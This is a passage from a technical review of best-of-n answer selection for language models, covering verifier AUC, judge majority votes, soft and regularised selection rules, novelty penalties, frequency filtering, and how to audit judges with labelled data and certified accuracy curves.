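gain at n = 2 = p × (1 − p) × (2 × AUC − 1)

This formula works only if the AUC comes from attempts at the same problem. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 for a verifier, based on 105,840 answers to 210 questions, and concludes that the score is a "stable and exploitable signal" for ranking and selection. But that AUC pools all the questions, so it also compares correct answers to easy questions with incorrect answers to hard ones, which best-of-n never does. The answers also came from 168 system configurations, and part of the AUC may come from the verifier recognising answers from the better configurations.

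Iyengar measured the difference for code changes on SWE-bench Verified. The AUC was 0.79 with all problems pooled and 0.75 within a problem. Problems that the agent solved more often got higher scores on average, with a correlation of 0.59. At p = 0.5 and n = 2, the gain would be 14.5 points using the pooled AUC and 12.5 using the within-problem AUC, so the pooled figure overstates the gain by about a sixth.

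That error is modest, but it could be larger in other cases. The verifier in the earlier example, which accepts every answer to the easy problems and none to the hard ones, has a pooled AUC of 0.90 but an AUC of 0.50 within each problem. *UniScale*'s 0.81 could in principle also overstate how well its verifier ranks answers to the same problem.

Even the AUC within a problem is a poor predictor of success at large n. Verifiers A and B in the table above have almost the same AUC, 0.895 and 0.903, but with 100 attempts their success rates are 54% and 97%. The AUC averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect attempts, and very few of those pairs involve the highest-scored 2% of attempts.

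### When more judges lower precision

One way to improve an accept-or-reject verifier is to take a majority vote of several judges. This works very well if their errors are independent. With three judges that each accept 90% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones, the majority accepts 97.2% of correct attempts and 2.8% of incorrect ones. If 5% of attempts are correct (p = 0.05), the ceiling on the accuracy of the kept attempt rises from 32% to 65%.

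Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third passed at least six of the eight judges. A single judge would probably accept such an answer, and adding more judges makes acceptance almost certain.

A majority vote pushes every answer towards the verdict that most judges already favour. It rejects wrong answers that fool few judges more reliably, and accepts wrong answers that fool most of them more reliably. The same happens to correct answers. Let T_k and F_k be the chances that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct and an incorrect answer. For a given problem, the ceiling is

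p × T_k / (p × T_k + (1 − p) × F_k)

which depends on the verdicts only through the ratio F_k / T_k. Asking k times instead of once therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Adding judges reduces precision if and only if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar gives two examples with p = 0.4 in which 60% of the wrong answers are each accepted by three quarters of the judges, and the rest are each accepted by one judge in twenty.

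| Correct answers | True acceptance, one call and very many | False acceptance, one call and very many | Ceiling, one call and very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% convince every judge, 10% convince none | 90% and 90% | 47% and 60% | 56% and 50% |
| Each convinces 60% of the judges | 60% and 100% | 47% and 60% | 46% and 53% |

The vote helps wrong answers by the same amount in both rows. It doesn't help correct answers in the top row, because the judges already agree about them. In the bottom row, it helps correct answers even more than wrong ones.

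To see which case real judges fall into, Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Problems on which nine calls lower the ceiling | 61% | at most 14% |
| Average ceiling, one call and nine | about 72% in both cases | 57% and 64% |
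| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points at n = 4, +4.8 at n = 64 |

The condition held overall on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, where the judges disagreed with one another about more of the wrong answers. The damage on MATH-500 was tiny, and the extra calls there were mainly a waste because, if a judge call uses as much of the budget as an attempt, eight more calls per answer use about as much as eight more answers. Under a fixed budget counted this way, always using nine calls fell short of the best division of the budget by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 points on GPQA. Never using more than one call fell short by 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 points on GPQA.

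Iyengar's formulas assume that the attempts at a problem are independent once its difficulty is fixed, so they don't cover near-duplicate attempts. The error rates come from public collections of answers, many written by models from 2024 or earlier, and will differ for current generators and judges.

### Filtering first and scoring afterwards

Several recent pipelines combine the two kinds of verifier: a filter passes or rejects each attempt, and a scoring model chooses among those that pass. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) describes such a system for small language models. To check a solution, the small model writes a short program that repeats the solution's calculations. The solution gets a 1 if the results match and a 0 if they don't. The system multiplies this number by a reward model's score and returns the solution with the highest product.

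The filter takes over work that small models do badly. In a test of verifying sums of three-digit numbers, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got much worse as the sums grew longer. Letting it run code removed most of the decline. On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter model with T1 outperformed a single model eight times its size, Llama 3.1 8B. That result reflects the extra attempts, the filter and the scoring model, which was trained on a larger model's verdicts.

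A filter also changes the scorer's task. With p = 0.3 and the 90% and 10% acceptance rates used above, an average of 3.4 out of ten attempts pass the filter, and 79% of these are correct, compared with 30% before filtering. But the scorer now has to detect the mistakes that the filter missed, so an AUC measured on unfiltered attempts may be too optimistic for this step.

The OpenHands coding agent described at the start also runs tests first and then applies a trained critic model. Choosing among five attempts this way raised its score by a moderate 5.8 points, but that total doesn't show how much the tests and the critic each contributed.

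### A learned checker for proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to verify than code or numerical answers, because there is nothing to run and no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes proofs and a learned verifier looks for errors in them. If the verifier misses a real error, it accepts a bad proof, which lowers the highest accuracy the system can reach. It can also report an error that isn't there and reject a good proof, so the system needs more attempts.

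The developers added a step called meta-verification, which checks whether the errors the verifier reports are real. They also trained the generator to find and correct problems in its own proofs before finishing them. As proofs became harder for people to label, they used more computation for verification and turned the resulting verdicts into new training labels.

Using a lot of computation per problem, the system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results are strong evidence that a system with a learned checker can work on very hard problems. But they measure the whole system, including a generator trained to write proofs that the verifier rates highly and to revise its own proofs, so they don't show how much selection helped.

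## Selection rules that rely less on the top score

Plain best-of-n always returns the top-scored candidate, even when the judge has badly overrated it. Generating fewer candidates, sometimes returning a lower-scored one, or checking the top score against other evidence can limit the resulting losses. Each of these methods also gives up some quality when the top-scored candidate is the best.

### A smaller n, chosen on labelled data

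Since selection makes any kind of answer at most n times as likely, lowering n is itself a safeguard. To find a good value, a team collects m candidates for each of many prompts, with scores and reference labels. It can then calculate how every n up to m would have done. If the candidates for a prompt are in order from lowest to highest score, the one in position j wins in a random group of n with probability

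C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula holds because the other n − 1 members of the group must all come from the j − 1 lower positions.

Suppose six candidates, ordered from lowest judge score to highest, have true qualities of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 20. The judge ranks the first five correctly but gives the worst candidate the highest score.

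| n | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 36.0 |
| 6 | 20.0 |

The best n for this prompt is 2. In practice, the team averages such curves over all its prompts and picks the n at the peak. The team needs to collect labels only once, and every later answer then takes less compute. But the team has to use the same n for every prompt, and even a large labelled set contains few examples of a rare flaw.

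### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n keeps all n candidates and draws the winner at random, giving higher-scored candidates a better chance:

P(candidate i wins) = e^(S_i/T) / (e^(S_1/T) + … + e^(S_n/T))

The temperature T applies to the selection step and is separate from the generator's temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes plain best-of-n, and as T grows, it becomes random choice. The table shows the selection chances for four scores.

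| Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70.4% | 37.5% |
| 0.80 | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| 0.60 | 3.5% | 20.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 11.3% |

The temperature also limits how much more common a flaw can become. If all scores lie within a range R, a kind of answer is most favoured when it has the highest possible score and all its rivals have the lowest. Even then, selection makes it more likely by a factor of at most

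n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−R/T))

which is never more than n or e^(R/T). With scores from 0 to 1 and T = 0.5, the factor stays below 7.4 however many candidates the generator writes, so a flaw in 1% of answers can reach at most 7.4% of users. At T = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, which is no protection at any ordinary n.

Unlike plain best-of-n, this rule depends on the size of the score differences. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving T, so a temperature that suits one judge may be wrong for another.

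### A regression model with an imperfect judge

Halder and Pehlevan worked out how the temperature affects the error in a model simple enough to solve. The generator is a Bayesian linear regression that draws its numerical predictions for each input from a normal distribution. The judge is another linear model that estimates the right number and scores each prediction by minus its squared distance from that estimate. Soft best-of-n then picks one prediction, and the error is that prediction's squared distance from the true number.

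Take an input whose true value is 0. The generator's predictions average 10 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's preferred value is −20. The judge therefore favours lower predictions, which is the right direction, but it aims too far. With unlimited samples, the returned predictions have an average of 10 − 30/(1 + T/200) and a variance of 100T/(T + 200), which gives these errors:

| Selection rule | Average squared error |
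|---|---|
| Random choice | 200 |
| Soft, unlimited samples, T = 2,000 | 144 |
| Soft, unlimited samples, T = 400 | 67 |
| Soft, unlimited samples, T = 100 | 133 |
| Plain, unlimited samples | 400 |
| Plain, five samples | 47 |

Plain selection from unlimited samples always returns −20, and its error is twice that of random choice. A temperature of 400 lowers the error to 67, close to the lowest that any temperature achieves with unlimited samples. However, plain best-of-n with only five samples has an even lower error.

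Halder and Pehlevan derive similar patterns from a high-temperature approximation. With a poor judge, extra samples always reduce the error if the temperature is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the error falls to a minimum and then rises as samples are added. For a fixed number of samples, the best temperature is higher when the judge is worse.

In their model, at any temperature above zero, the best judge's preferred value lies slightly past the truth, on the side away from the generator's average. Soft selection leaves the returned predictions partway between that average and the judge's preferred value, so moving the preferred value slightly past the truth brings the predictions closer to it. With a perfect judge and plain selection, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of samples, because the distance from the truth to the nearest of k predictions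 shrinks roughly as 1/k.

Halder and Pehlevan then looked for the same patterns on GSM8K problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the judge. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples and at a temperature above zero. A more detailed judging prompt, which made the judge stronger, lowered the best temperature. With a much better judge, a reward model that checks each step of a solution, errors fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. They call these checks qualitative, and a team can't use a regression model to determine the best temperature for its own judge.

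### Hedging: finding where true quality stops rising

*Hedging* is the name that Khalaf and colleagues give to setting n or the temperature so that selection stops before it does harm. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both a judge score and a true score. The true scores can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The algorithm first replaces each judge score with its percentile u, which puts every judge on the same scale from 0 to 1. It then estimates q(u), the average true quality at each percentile, and looks for the n at which the expected quality of the winner stops changing:

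∫ q(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

The left side is the slope of Q(n), the expected quality of the chosen answer. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true quality and score percentile have zero covariance among the answers the rule returns. Lowering the temperature helps as long as higher-scored answers in this group are still better on average.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded measure of quality, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. The earlier judge that gave a random 1% of candidates a three-point bonus is a counterexample, because accuracy rose, fell and rose again as n grew. The claim holds if q(u) has at most one turning point. If that isn't known, calculating the whole curve is safer than searching for a zero slope, because the search might stop at a minimum.

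The team tested hedging in an artificial setting with 60,000 answers to one prompt. True quality matched the judge's score except among the top-scored answers, where it fell as the score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n at the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. Both rules used the same n, so the result doesn't show that soft best-of-n beats plain best-of-n with a smaller n.

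A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores, and the judges were small 44-million-parameter models trained on that model's preferences. In some runs, the team reversed a quarter of the training preferences to imitate disagreement between people. When plain best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and stayed there. Its benefit was stability at large n, since plain best-of-n could reach its own peak with fewer candidates. When the judge's scores always conflicted with true quality, the best setting was to choose an answer at random.

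Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and T. Khalaf and colleagues propose *best-of-Poisson* to reduce these to one. For each prompt, it draws a random number of candidates, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the one with the top score. It therefore uses μ + 1 candidates on average. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the results are almost the same as those of soft best-of-n with unlimited candidates. True quality still rises and then falls as μ grows, so μ needs tuning too.

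### Regularised selection and a random pick from the top

Another group of methods builds on *pessimism*, a principle from reinforcement learning, which means avoiding choices whose high estimated value might be an error. Huang and colleagues apply it by penalising selection that moves too far from the generator's usual answers. Their algorithm has a setting β for the strength of the penalty:

1. Write n candidates and score them.
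2. Find the cutoff at which the average excess of the scores over the cutoff equals β, counting lower scores as zero.
3. Go through candidates one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its excess.
4. Return the first accepted candidate.

For the four scores above, β = 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.5. The excesses are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.2. If the highest possible score is 1, the algorithm divides each excess by 0.5, so the acceptance probabilities are 80%, 60%, 20% and 0%. If candidates keep arriving in these proportions, the algorithm returns the top-scored one half the time. It can raise the probability of any kind of answer by a factor of at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Writing more candidates takes more compute and makes the cutoff more accurate, but it doesn't raise this limit much, so the risk depends on β rather than n.

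Sriraman and Block get a simpler rule by penalising selection differently. The system writes n candidates, keeps the top-scored 1/M of them, and returns one of these at random. This makes a flaw at most about M times as likely as in a single answer written without selection, even if n is very large. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter.

The table compares the rules on the same four candidates. The three lower-scored candidates have a true quality equal to their scores. The fourth, which scored 0.90, has a true quality of either 0.90 or 0.20.

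| Rule | Average quality if the top candidate is worth 0.90 | Average quality if it is worth 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, all four | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| Plain, two of the four at random | 0.817 | 0.467 |
| Soft, T = 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.370 |
| Soft, T = 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.478 |
| Regularised, β = 0.2 | 0.825 | 0.475 |
| Random pick from the top half | 0.850 | 0.500 |
| Random choice | 0.650 | 0.475 |

Every cautious rule gives up some quality when the judge is right but loses less when it is wrong. Plain selection from two candidates comes close to the regularised rule in both columns and needs half as many answers.

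Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on mathematics and science questions with several generators and reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single answer from Mistral-7B. Plain best-of-n used 8,192 candidates, and the regularised algorithm used up to 8,192 with the best β.

| Reward model | Regularised | Plain, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +4% | −12% |
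| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +25% | +22% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +57% | +58% |
| ARMO-RM, 8 billion | +53% | +64% |

Regularisation turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest judge, but reduced a large gain with the strongest. The comparison favours the regularised algorithm because the team tuned β but not n. They report that plain best-of-n performed about as well when n was well tuned. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong labels, for which plain best-of-n is close to optimal, and suggest that finer measures, such as whether a whole proof is correct, might show a larger difference.

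No similar test supports picking at random from the top candidates, but we can roughly estimate the benefit from the earlier example with the 1% flaw. Plain best-of-n peaked there at 53.1 points with five candidates. A random pick from the top 20 of 100 candidates returns a flawed answer 5% of the time and averages about 54.2 points, which is about one point better but takes twenty times as many candidates. Sriraman and Block themselves expect plain best-of-n to remain dominant wherever a team doesn't need performance to hold up as n grows.

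### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

All the rules so far treat a high score with the same suspicion, whatever the answer looks like. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unusual to the judge. Their method takes its name from a technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning system for exploring situations that it can't yet predict. Caution penalises them:

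1. Take the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers from one of its middle layers.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce this list for ordinary answers from the generator.
3. For each new candidate, measure the predictor's squared error, α.
4. Return the candidate with the highest S − λα, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The predictor reproduces the list well for answers like those in its training data and poorly for others, so α measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Training the predictor requires prompts and generated answers but no labels. At selection time, calculating α takes about as much compute as scoring the candidate.

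Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the judge, for n from 1 to 512. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best n, then at n = 512.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Judge with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
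| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The first figure in each cell is the fair comparison with a well-tuned n. There, caution added 3.3 points on GSM8K and about one point on each of the other two sets, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. The much larger gains at n = 512 mostly reflect how far plain best-of-n had fallen by then.

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the best results came from using the penalty alone to choose the most familiar answer. The judge was so unreliable on these problems that adding its score made the choice worse.

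Part of this signal may concern format. In one example, the judge's top choice among 1,000 solutions was long, wrong, and missing the required final line with the answer. Caution moved it down to 996th. In another, caution moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. Familiarity is a useful sign when good answers follow a standard pattern, but it would count against an original proof or an unusual and better way to write a program. It also doesn't help detect common mistakes, because they appear often in the predictor's training data.

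When the team replaced the reward model's representation with that of a randomly initialised network, peak accuracy on GSM8K was no better than with the judge alone. Larger predictors reproduced the representations more accurately but made selection slightly worse, probably because they also reproduced them well for unfamiliar answers.

### Restricting the choice to frequent answers

Agreement among candidates is another source of evidence outside the judge's score. Halder and Pehlevan describe a 2025 method by Di and colleagues that uses frequency to narrow the choice to plausible answers and then picks among them by score. For a mathematics problem, a simple version works like this:

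1. Write 20 solutions and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer that fewer than three solutions reach.
3. Return the highest-scored solution among the rest.

Suppose nine solutions end in 42, seven end in 36, and four each end in a different number. If one of those four gets the judge's top score, plain best-of-n returns it, while the filtered rule chooses between 42 and 36. A majority vote would return 42 whatever the scores, but the filtered rule can return 36 if the judge scores it higher.

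Requiring an answer to appear in at least three of 20 solutions is very effective against rare errors. If each solution has a 1% chance of ending in a particular wrong answer that the judge overrates, at least one of the 20 does so 18% of the time, but three or more do so only 0.1% of the time. However, the filter also rejects most rare correct answers. On a hard problem where each solution has a 5% chance of being correct, at least one of 20 is correct 64% of the time, but a correct answer passes the filter only 8% of the time. A lower threshold would help but weaken the protection against errors, while more candidates would help but require more computation.

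Agreement is misleading when the candidates share a mistake. They all come from the same generator, so if it tends to misread a question, many of them will agree on the same wrong answer. Generating more candidates makes that answer look better supported without making it more likely to be right. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the most common answer was often wrong even though at least one candidate was correct.

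A low generator temperature can also create agreement by producing near-copies of one solution, which are not separate pieces of evidence. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 20 random guesses give each option five votes on average, so all four would usually pass a threshold of three. Essays and summaries rarely match exactly, so the system first has to group those that make the same claims, and grouping errors affect the count.

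### Can any of these rules improve on the judge?

Changing the selection rule can't add ranking information that the judge lacks, which is the main objection to doing so. If scores are unrelated to quality for a given prompt, plain, soft and regularised selection all return answers of average quality, as does a random pick from the top-scored answers. These rules only change how often the system returns answers from each part of the score range. They can limit losses where the judge overrates answers, but they can't identify the better of two equally scored candidates.

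These rules also make selection worse when the judge is reliable. Under the normal formula, the gain is ρσ times the average standardised score of the returned answers, and always taking the top answer makes that average as high as possible. With ρ = 0.3, σ = 10 and n = 100, plain best-of-n gains 7.5 points, while a random pick from the top 20 gains about 4.2, the same as plain best-of-n with about eight candidates.

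Choosing a smaller n may therefore work as well as a more complicated rule, and the tests mostly support this. The regularised algorithm performed about as well as plain best-of-n with a well-tuned n, and soft best-of-n reached about the same peak. Both also have their own setting, which a team has to choose using the same kind of labelled data it would use to tune n. They are more attractive when n has to be large for some other reason, or when the best n varies too much between prompts for any single value to be safe.

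The objection applies only partly to caution and frequency filtering, because each adds evidence that isn't in the judge's score. That may explain why caution did better than a well-tuned n on GSM8K. Labelled data can add evidence too. If labels show that answers in the top 1% of scores are usually bad, a team can rank those answers lower and choose the highest-scored of the rest. Unlike isotonic calibration, this changes the order of the candidates, but it requires enough labels among the top scores to tell a real drop in quality from chance.

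## Testing a judge before it is used to choose

Most of these safeguards need labelled answers for tuning, and the same labels can show whether selection helps at all. The most direct test copies the system that users will get:

1. Draw a random sample of real prompts.
2. For each prompt, write n candidates with the generator, temperature and system prompt that the product will use.
3. Score them with the judge, using the final rating prompt.
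4. Have people label every candidate without seeing its score.
5. For each prompt, record the label that random, judged and perfect choice would get. If several candidates share the top score, average their labels.
6. Average the three figures over all prompts.

Selection helps if the judge's choices are better on average than random choices. The three averages together give the recovery. Landesberg also recommends reporting the within-prompt correlation and the tie rate, because they help explain a low recovery.

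Random errors in the labels don't bias the measured gain of judged choice over random choice, because the judge never sees the labels. But they make perfect choice look too good, because the highest label is often one with a large positive error. If four candidates are equally good and the labels have an error of 5 points, perfect choice appears to gain about 5 points when the true gain is zero. Measured recovery is therefore too low.

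### Matching the test to real use

Adding an obviously bad candidate to each set can triple recovery without improving any answer that users see, so the test should include bad candidates only as often as the generator produces them. The mix of prompts also affects the result. In Landesberg's audit, GPT-5's accuracy was 72.8% on long answers and 63.7% on short ones. At those rates, its accuracy would be about 71% in a test with 80% long answers, but about 65.5% in a product with 80% short answers.

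A judge should be tested again when the generator changes. One reason, according to Iyengar, is that the same tests or judge may accept the new generator's mistakes more often. The gain from selection can also shrink even if the judge ranks answers as well as before. With n = 2 and the within-problem AUC of 0.75 from the earlier example, selection adds 12.5 points if the generator is right half the time. If an upgrade makes it right 90% of the time, selection adds only 4.5 points, because far fewer problems have one correct and one incorrect candidate. A different temperature or system prompt can change the gain in the same way.

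### One labelled pool gives the whole curve

The earlier formula for finding the best n from m labelled candidates per prompt assumed that no scores tie, but many judges tie often. Suppose d candidates share a score and c candidates score lower. One of the d wins with probability

[C(c + d, n) − C(c, n)] / C(m, n)

The first term counts the groups in which no candidate scores above the tied ones, and the second subtracts those that contain none of the tied candidates. Multiplying each probability by the average label at that score and adding the results gives the expected quality at n. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, credit this estimator to WebGPT and to Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation study. The estimator is unbiased because any group of n from the pool has the same distribution as n new candidates.

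Suppose there are five candidates. The one with the lowest score has a label of 30, three tied in the middle have labels of 50, 60 and 70, and the one with the highest score has a label of 55. Ranking them by label instead of score gives the curve for a judge that always picks the best candidate.

| n | Winner from the tied three | Winner is the top-scored | Judged choice | Perfect choice | Recovery |
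|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 53.0 | 53.0 | |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 58.0 | 62.0 | 56% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 57.0 | 65.5 | 32% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 56.0 | 68.0 | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 55.0 | 70.0 | 12% |

The groups must not contain the same candidate twice. If a team draws five times with replacement from this pool, it misses the top-scored candidate a third of the time, so the result resembles selection with a smaller n.

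The 1,820 groups of four that can be drawn from 16 labelled candidates overlap heavily and all come from one prompt, so they don't replace a larger sample of prompts. The estimate is least stable when n is close to m, because it then depends on one or two top-scored candidates per prompt.

### What a certified curve costs

A team that picks the best n from such a curve is choosing the highest of many noisy estimates, so the winner's curse applies to the choice of n too. Sarkar and Baichoo address this with a band around the whole curve. With 95% probability, the band contains the true accuracy at every n up to a chosen limit, so it remains valid even if the team picks n after seeing the results.

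Such a band can be expensive. For 100 questions, n up to 64 and a margin of 1/32 (about 3.1 percentage points) either way, a standard fixed design needs 192,000 answers. Much of that cost comes from differences between questions. If q is the chance that the selected answer to a question is correct, and θ is the average of q over all questions, the variance of correctness is

θ(1 − θ) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q between questions

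Suppose q is 95% for half of the questions and 5% for the other half. The total variance is 0.25, and 81% of it lies between questions. Sarkar and Baichoo found that this share was about three quarters at n = 64 in their data. A test that visits every question equally often can exclude the between-question variance from its error, provided the error calculation accounts for how small the remaining variance is.

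The *paired audit* writes two fresh series of answers to every question. If a selected answer is correct with probability q, the selected answers from the two series differ in correctness with probability 2q(1 − q), so their rate of disagreement directly measures the remaining variance. The audit repeats this until the band is narrow enough, shortening the series once the results for larger values of n are settled. On 100 mathematics, science and engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, it needed 79,133 answers, 41% of the number required by the fixed design, and generating them cost $1.91 instead of $4.61.

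When people have to write the labels, labelling is often the larger expense, but the audit needs few labels. As answers are added one by one, the judge's choice changes only when a new answer beats all earlier scores. Without ties, the tenth answer does so with probability 1/10, and a series of 64 answers contains about 4.7 such answers on average, counting the first. Labelling these is enough to plot judged choice at every n up to 64, and the first answer in each series also supplies the random baseline. Labels for all 64 answers are needed only to plot perfect choice.

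The paired audit saves resources in some settings but not others. On 185 sets of stored answers and scores, its median resource use was 0.74 times that of the least resource-intensive competing certified method at a limit of n = 64, and 0.53 times at 1,024. With a margin of 1/16, it used more on every set. An ordinary bootstrap band, which resamples the existing answers, missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%, compared with the intended 5%). Many teams could accept that small excess for a low-stakes choice of n.

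The curves give some reason to trust moderate values of n. The median curve came within 3.1 points of its best accuracy by n = 10. On all 217 sets that Sarkar and Baichoo examined, including 32 used during development, accuracy at n = 64 was at most 3.1 points below its peak. The scorers were mostly reward models and other verifiers, and the questions came mainly from mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the result provides little evidence about open-ended writing.

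Selection added little in the MMLU-Pro study, which scored each answer by the generator's own average log-probability per token. Accuracy rose from 73.6% with one answer to 76.7%, while coverage reached 96.0%, so recovery was about 14%. A majority vote did better, at 78.7%. The 3.1-point gain from selection is no larger than the band's margin, so a certified curve this wide is a poor way to confirm it. Comparing judged and random choice on the same candidates is a more sensitive test.

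The band also covers only the 100 questions in the test. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo add a margin of

√(log(2K/α) / (2M))

where K is the largest n, M is the number of questions and α is the extra chance of error. With K = 64 and α = 5%, this adds about 20 points either way for 100 questions and 2.8 points for 5,000. The bound is cautious, but a team that wants to predict results for future users should spend its budget on more prompts before it writes more answers to each one.

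### How many prompts to label

Landesberg hid the labels for a random share of the 5,000 Arena prompts and estimated recovery again, combining the remaining labels with predictions from the judge's scores.

| Labelled prompts | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| about 2,500 | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| about 1,300 | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| about 500 | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

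Testing the judge on 500 prompts with four candidates each took 2,000 labels. That was enough to show that the judge beat random choice, but not enough to distinguish a recovery of 20% from one of 27%. By the square-root rule, about 110 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true recovery of 21%, while narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take almost 1,000. These numbers depend on how much the candidates differ, so another product may need more or fewer prompts.

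Prompts for labelling should be drawn at random. Landesberg tried favouring prompts on which the judge's top two scores were close, expecting those labels to be more informative. With half the prompts labelled, this doubled the variance of the estimate.

A test of this size can easily miss a rare flaw. With 50 prompts and four candidates each, answers with the 1% flaw from the earlier example would win on about two prompts, which a team might dismiss as bad luck. If the team instead generates 100 candidates per prompt and labels only the 50 winners, flawed answers win on about 32 prompts. This stress test exaggerates the harm at n = 4, but it shows what kind of answer the judge overrates.

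Choosing the best setting takes less precision than forecasting how well each setting will perform. Iyengar built a planner that learns from a small labelled pilot, usually with 32 answers per problem on half the problems, and then chooses the generator, the number of answers and the amount of checking for the other half. The best version of the planner for each task came within 0.65 points of the best setting in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one task. In one test on MATH, the planner's largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, yet its choices were only 0.54 points short of the best setting. Most of the forecasting error in such tests affects all settings similarly, for example when the pilot happens to contain easier problems, so it barely changes their ranking. A team should therefore compare rival judges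 on the same prompts and candidates.

### Do public benchmarks predict the gain?

A public benchmark can help a team shortlist judges, but its score is a poor predictor of the gain from selection. That gain depends on how much a generator's answers to the same prompt differ, which a benchmark with its own fixed answers can't measure. Landesberg's recovery figures on public data ranged from 31.8% on mathematics problems from PPE, a collection for testing reward models, to 86.7% on RewardBench 2.

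Recovery also varied when the judge stayed the same. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it ranged from 43.6% on 500 Arena prompts to 2.2% in the 24-prompt pilot, although much of that gap may be noise.

Benchmarks in which a judge chooses from several answers are closer to best-of-n selection than those built on pairs. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen et al., 2026), cited by Landesberg, makes this argument for instruction-following. Even so, choosing between one good answer and several clearly worse ones is easier than choosing among four similar answers from one generator.

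### Picking the sound answer from a set

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of deliberately similar alternatives. They copied records of research agents, which search the web and write reports with sources, and had a language model insert one specific error into each copy. The error might be an invented finding, a search that ignores part of the question, or a citation that doesn't support its claim. Two annotators checked that the error was present in the altered copy and absent from the original. The benchmark has 472 such pairs, and a judge succeeds on a pair if it scores the original higher.

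The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with reasoning errors, 54.5% with tool-use errors and 47.5% with errors in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so these rates are not directly comparable with a coin flip. Ties are likely because the scores run from 1 to 5 and the change is small relative to a long text. In best-of-n, a judge that often gives tied scores would still choose correctly some of the time by luck.

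Wang and colleagues then tested selection from a set, in which the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once. Success rates fell, most when the judge had to compare the agents' full working records instead of their final reports. Part of this drop comes from having more answers to choose from. A judge that assigns scores at random, without ties, succeeds on 50% of pairs but picks the original from only 20% of sets of five and 12.5% of sets of eight. A lower success rate in larger sets therefore doesn't prove that the judge's ranking got worse. The test also counts every wrong pick equally, so it doesn't measure how much quality is lost.

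A judge's success on pairs overstates how often it will find the one sound answer in a set. Scoring smaller pieces of text improved detection in the pair test. With a fixed list of criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 24.1% of reasoning errors when it scored whole records and 55.4% when it scored individual steps. A deployed system would have to score every step, because the one containing the error isn't identified in advance.

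### Sending uncertain prompts to a better judge

If a cheap judge often chooses badly, a system can send some prompts to a more expensive one. This saves money only if the system can predict which prompts will benefit. Landesberg tested several signals for predicting this. The reference labels stood in for the more expensive judge, so every prompt sent on got the best of its four candidates.

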